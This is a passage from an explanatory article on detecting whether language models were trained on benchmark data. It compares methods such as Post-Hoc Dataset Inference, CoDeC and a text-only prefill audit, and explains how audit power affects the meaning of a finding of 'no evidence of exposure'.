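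Post-Hoc Dataset Inference creates its own reference sample by training a small model to write similar text. When the small model learned from 2,000 texts, its imitations were poor enough that a classifier could distinguish them from the real texts with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. The detector was right in 12 of 32 cases, fewer than if it had always answered "not seen". When the small model learned from nearly all the data, the AUROC fell to about 0.55 and the detector was right in 23 cases, but few benchmarks have that much text.

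CoDeC places another item from the same data set before each test item and checks whether this lowers the probability the model assigns to the test item. The added item usually helps a model predict unfamiliar text but can interfere with text it has memorised. CoDeC can distinguish broad types of source, but it cannot distinguish items the model has seen from unseen items of the same kind. In 32 tests on Pythia models, it flagged every case, and half of the flags were false alarms.

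### An audit that needs only text

All three detectors need token probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, use a version of CoDeC's idea that needs only the model's output:

1. Give the model a document up to some point and record whether it predicts the next token correctly.
2. Repeat this with extracts from three similar documents placed in front.
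3. Count how often the extra text turns a right prediction into a wrong one, and how often it does the reverse.

The extra text mostly helps with unfamiliar documents, but it does harm more often with memorised ones. In each document, the method checks up to 16 positions where a run of words also appears in the added extracts. This takes at most 3,200 requests for 100 documents.

On 11 open models, the method detected 116 of 129 data sets that the models had trained on (90%) and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 that they hadn't (5%). The best of the other text-only methods detected 51. The unseen data sets were mostly newer than the seen ones, and a classifier given only the text could partly separate them, with an AUROC of 0.72. Lau and colleagues therefore fine-tuned 56 versions of various models on randomly chosen data sets. On these models, the method detected 68% at the same false positive rate,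 with an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.952 in the first test.

They also trained one model on GSM8K but not on a set of programming problems, and another on the programming problems but not GSM8K. Both times, the method gave the higher score to the set the model had been trained on. This is good evidence that the method responds to exposure and not just to differences between texts.

The detection rates are for data sets that the models had trained on in full, usually large collections such as GitHub or Wikipedia. For single documents the AUROC was 0.780, which corresponds to an efficacy of about 1.1 if the scores are roughly normal. At that efficacy, the smallest exposed fraction that an audit of 100 documents could detect is about 23% by the formula. Such an audit would probably miss a few dozen leaked questions in a benchmark of 1,000.

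The method also requires "prefill", which lets the user write the beginning of the model's answer. Some companies have withdrawn this feature for newer models. Lau and colleagues tried the method on five commercial models with little success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, so their results were unreliable. On two DeepSeek models and Kimi K2.6, old data sets that the models had very likely seen scored about the same as new ones from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the new data sets on any of the five models. This doesn't show that the models hadn't seen MMLU, because a strong model predicts such text so well that the added extracts rarely change anything.

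### What "no evidence of exposure" is worth

The more power a test has, the more reassuring a negative result is. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to have seen none of a benchmark or 10% of it. An audit with 2,470 questions and a detector with an efficacy of 0.5 has 80% power to detect that exposure. If it finds nothing, the probability of exposure falls from 50% to 17%. If the alternative is instead that the model has seen 1% of the benchmark, the same audit has 8% power, and finding nothing lowers the probability only to 49%.

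A finding of "no evidence of exposure" means little unless the auditor also reports what level of exposure the test could have detected. Shihab and colleagues compared seven kinds of detector and found that none provides this figure in advance. A p-value doesn't provide it either, since a value of 0.5 can come from a clean benchmark or from a test too weak to detect anything.

Measuring the test's power requires questions that the model is known to have seen and similar questions it is known not to have seen. A developer can arrange this by adding its own test sets to the training data, as Oren and colleagues did. An outsider auditing a closed model usually can't, and has to report the result for a range of assumed efficacies. With 1,000 questions, a negative result is good evidence against exposure of 8% or more if the efficacy is 1. If the efficacy is 0.1, the test would probably miss at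 least a fifth of cases in which the model had seen three quarters of the benchmark.
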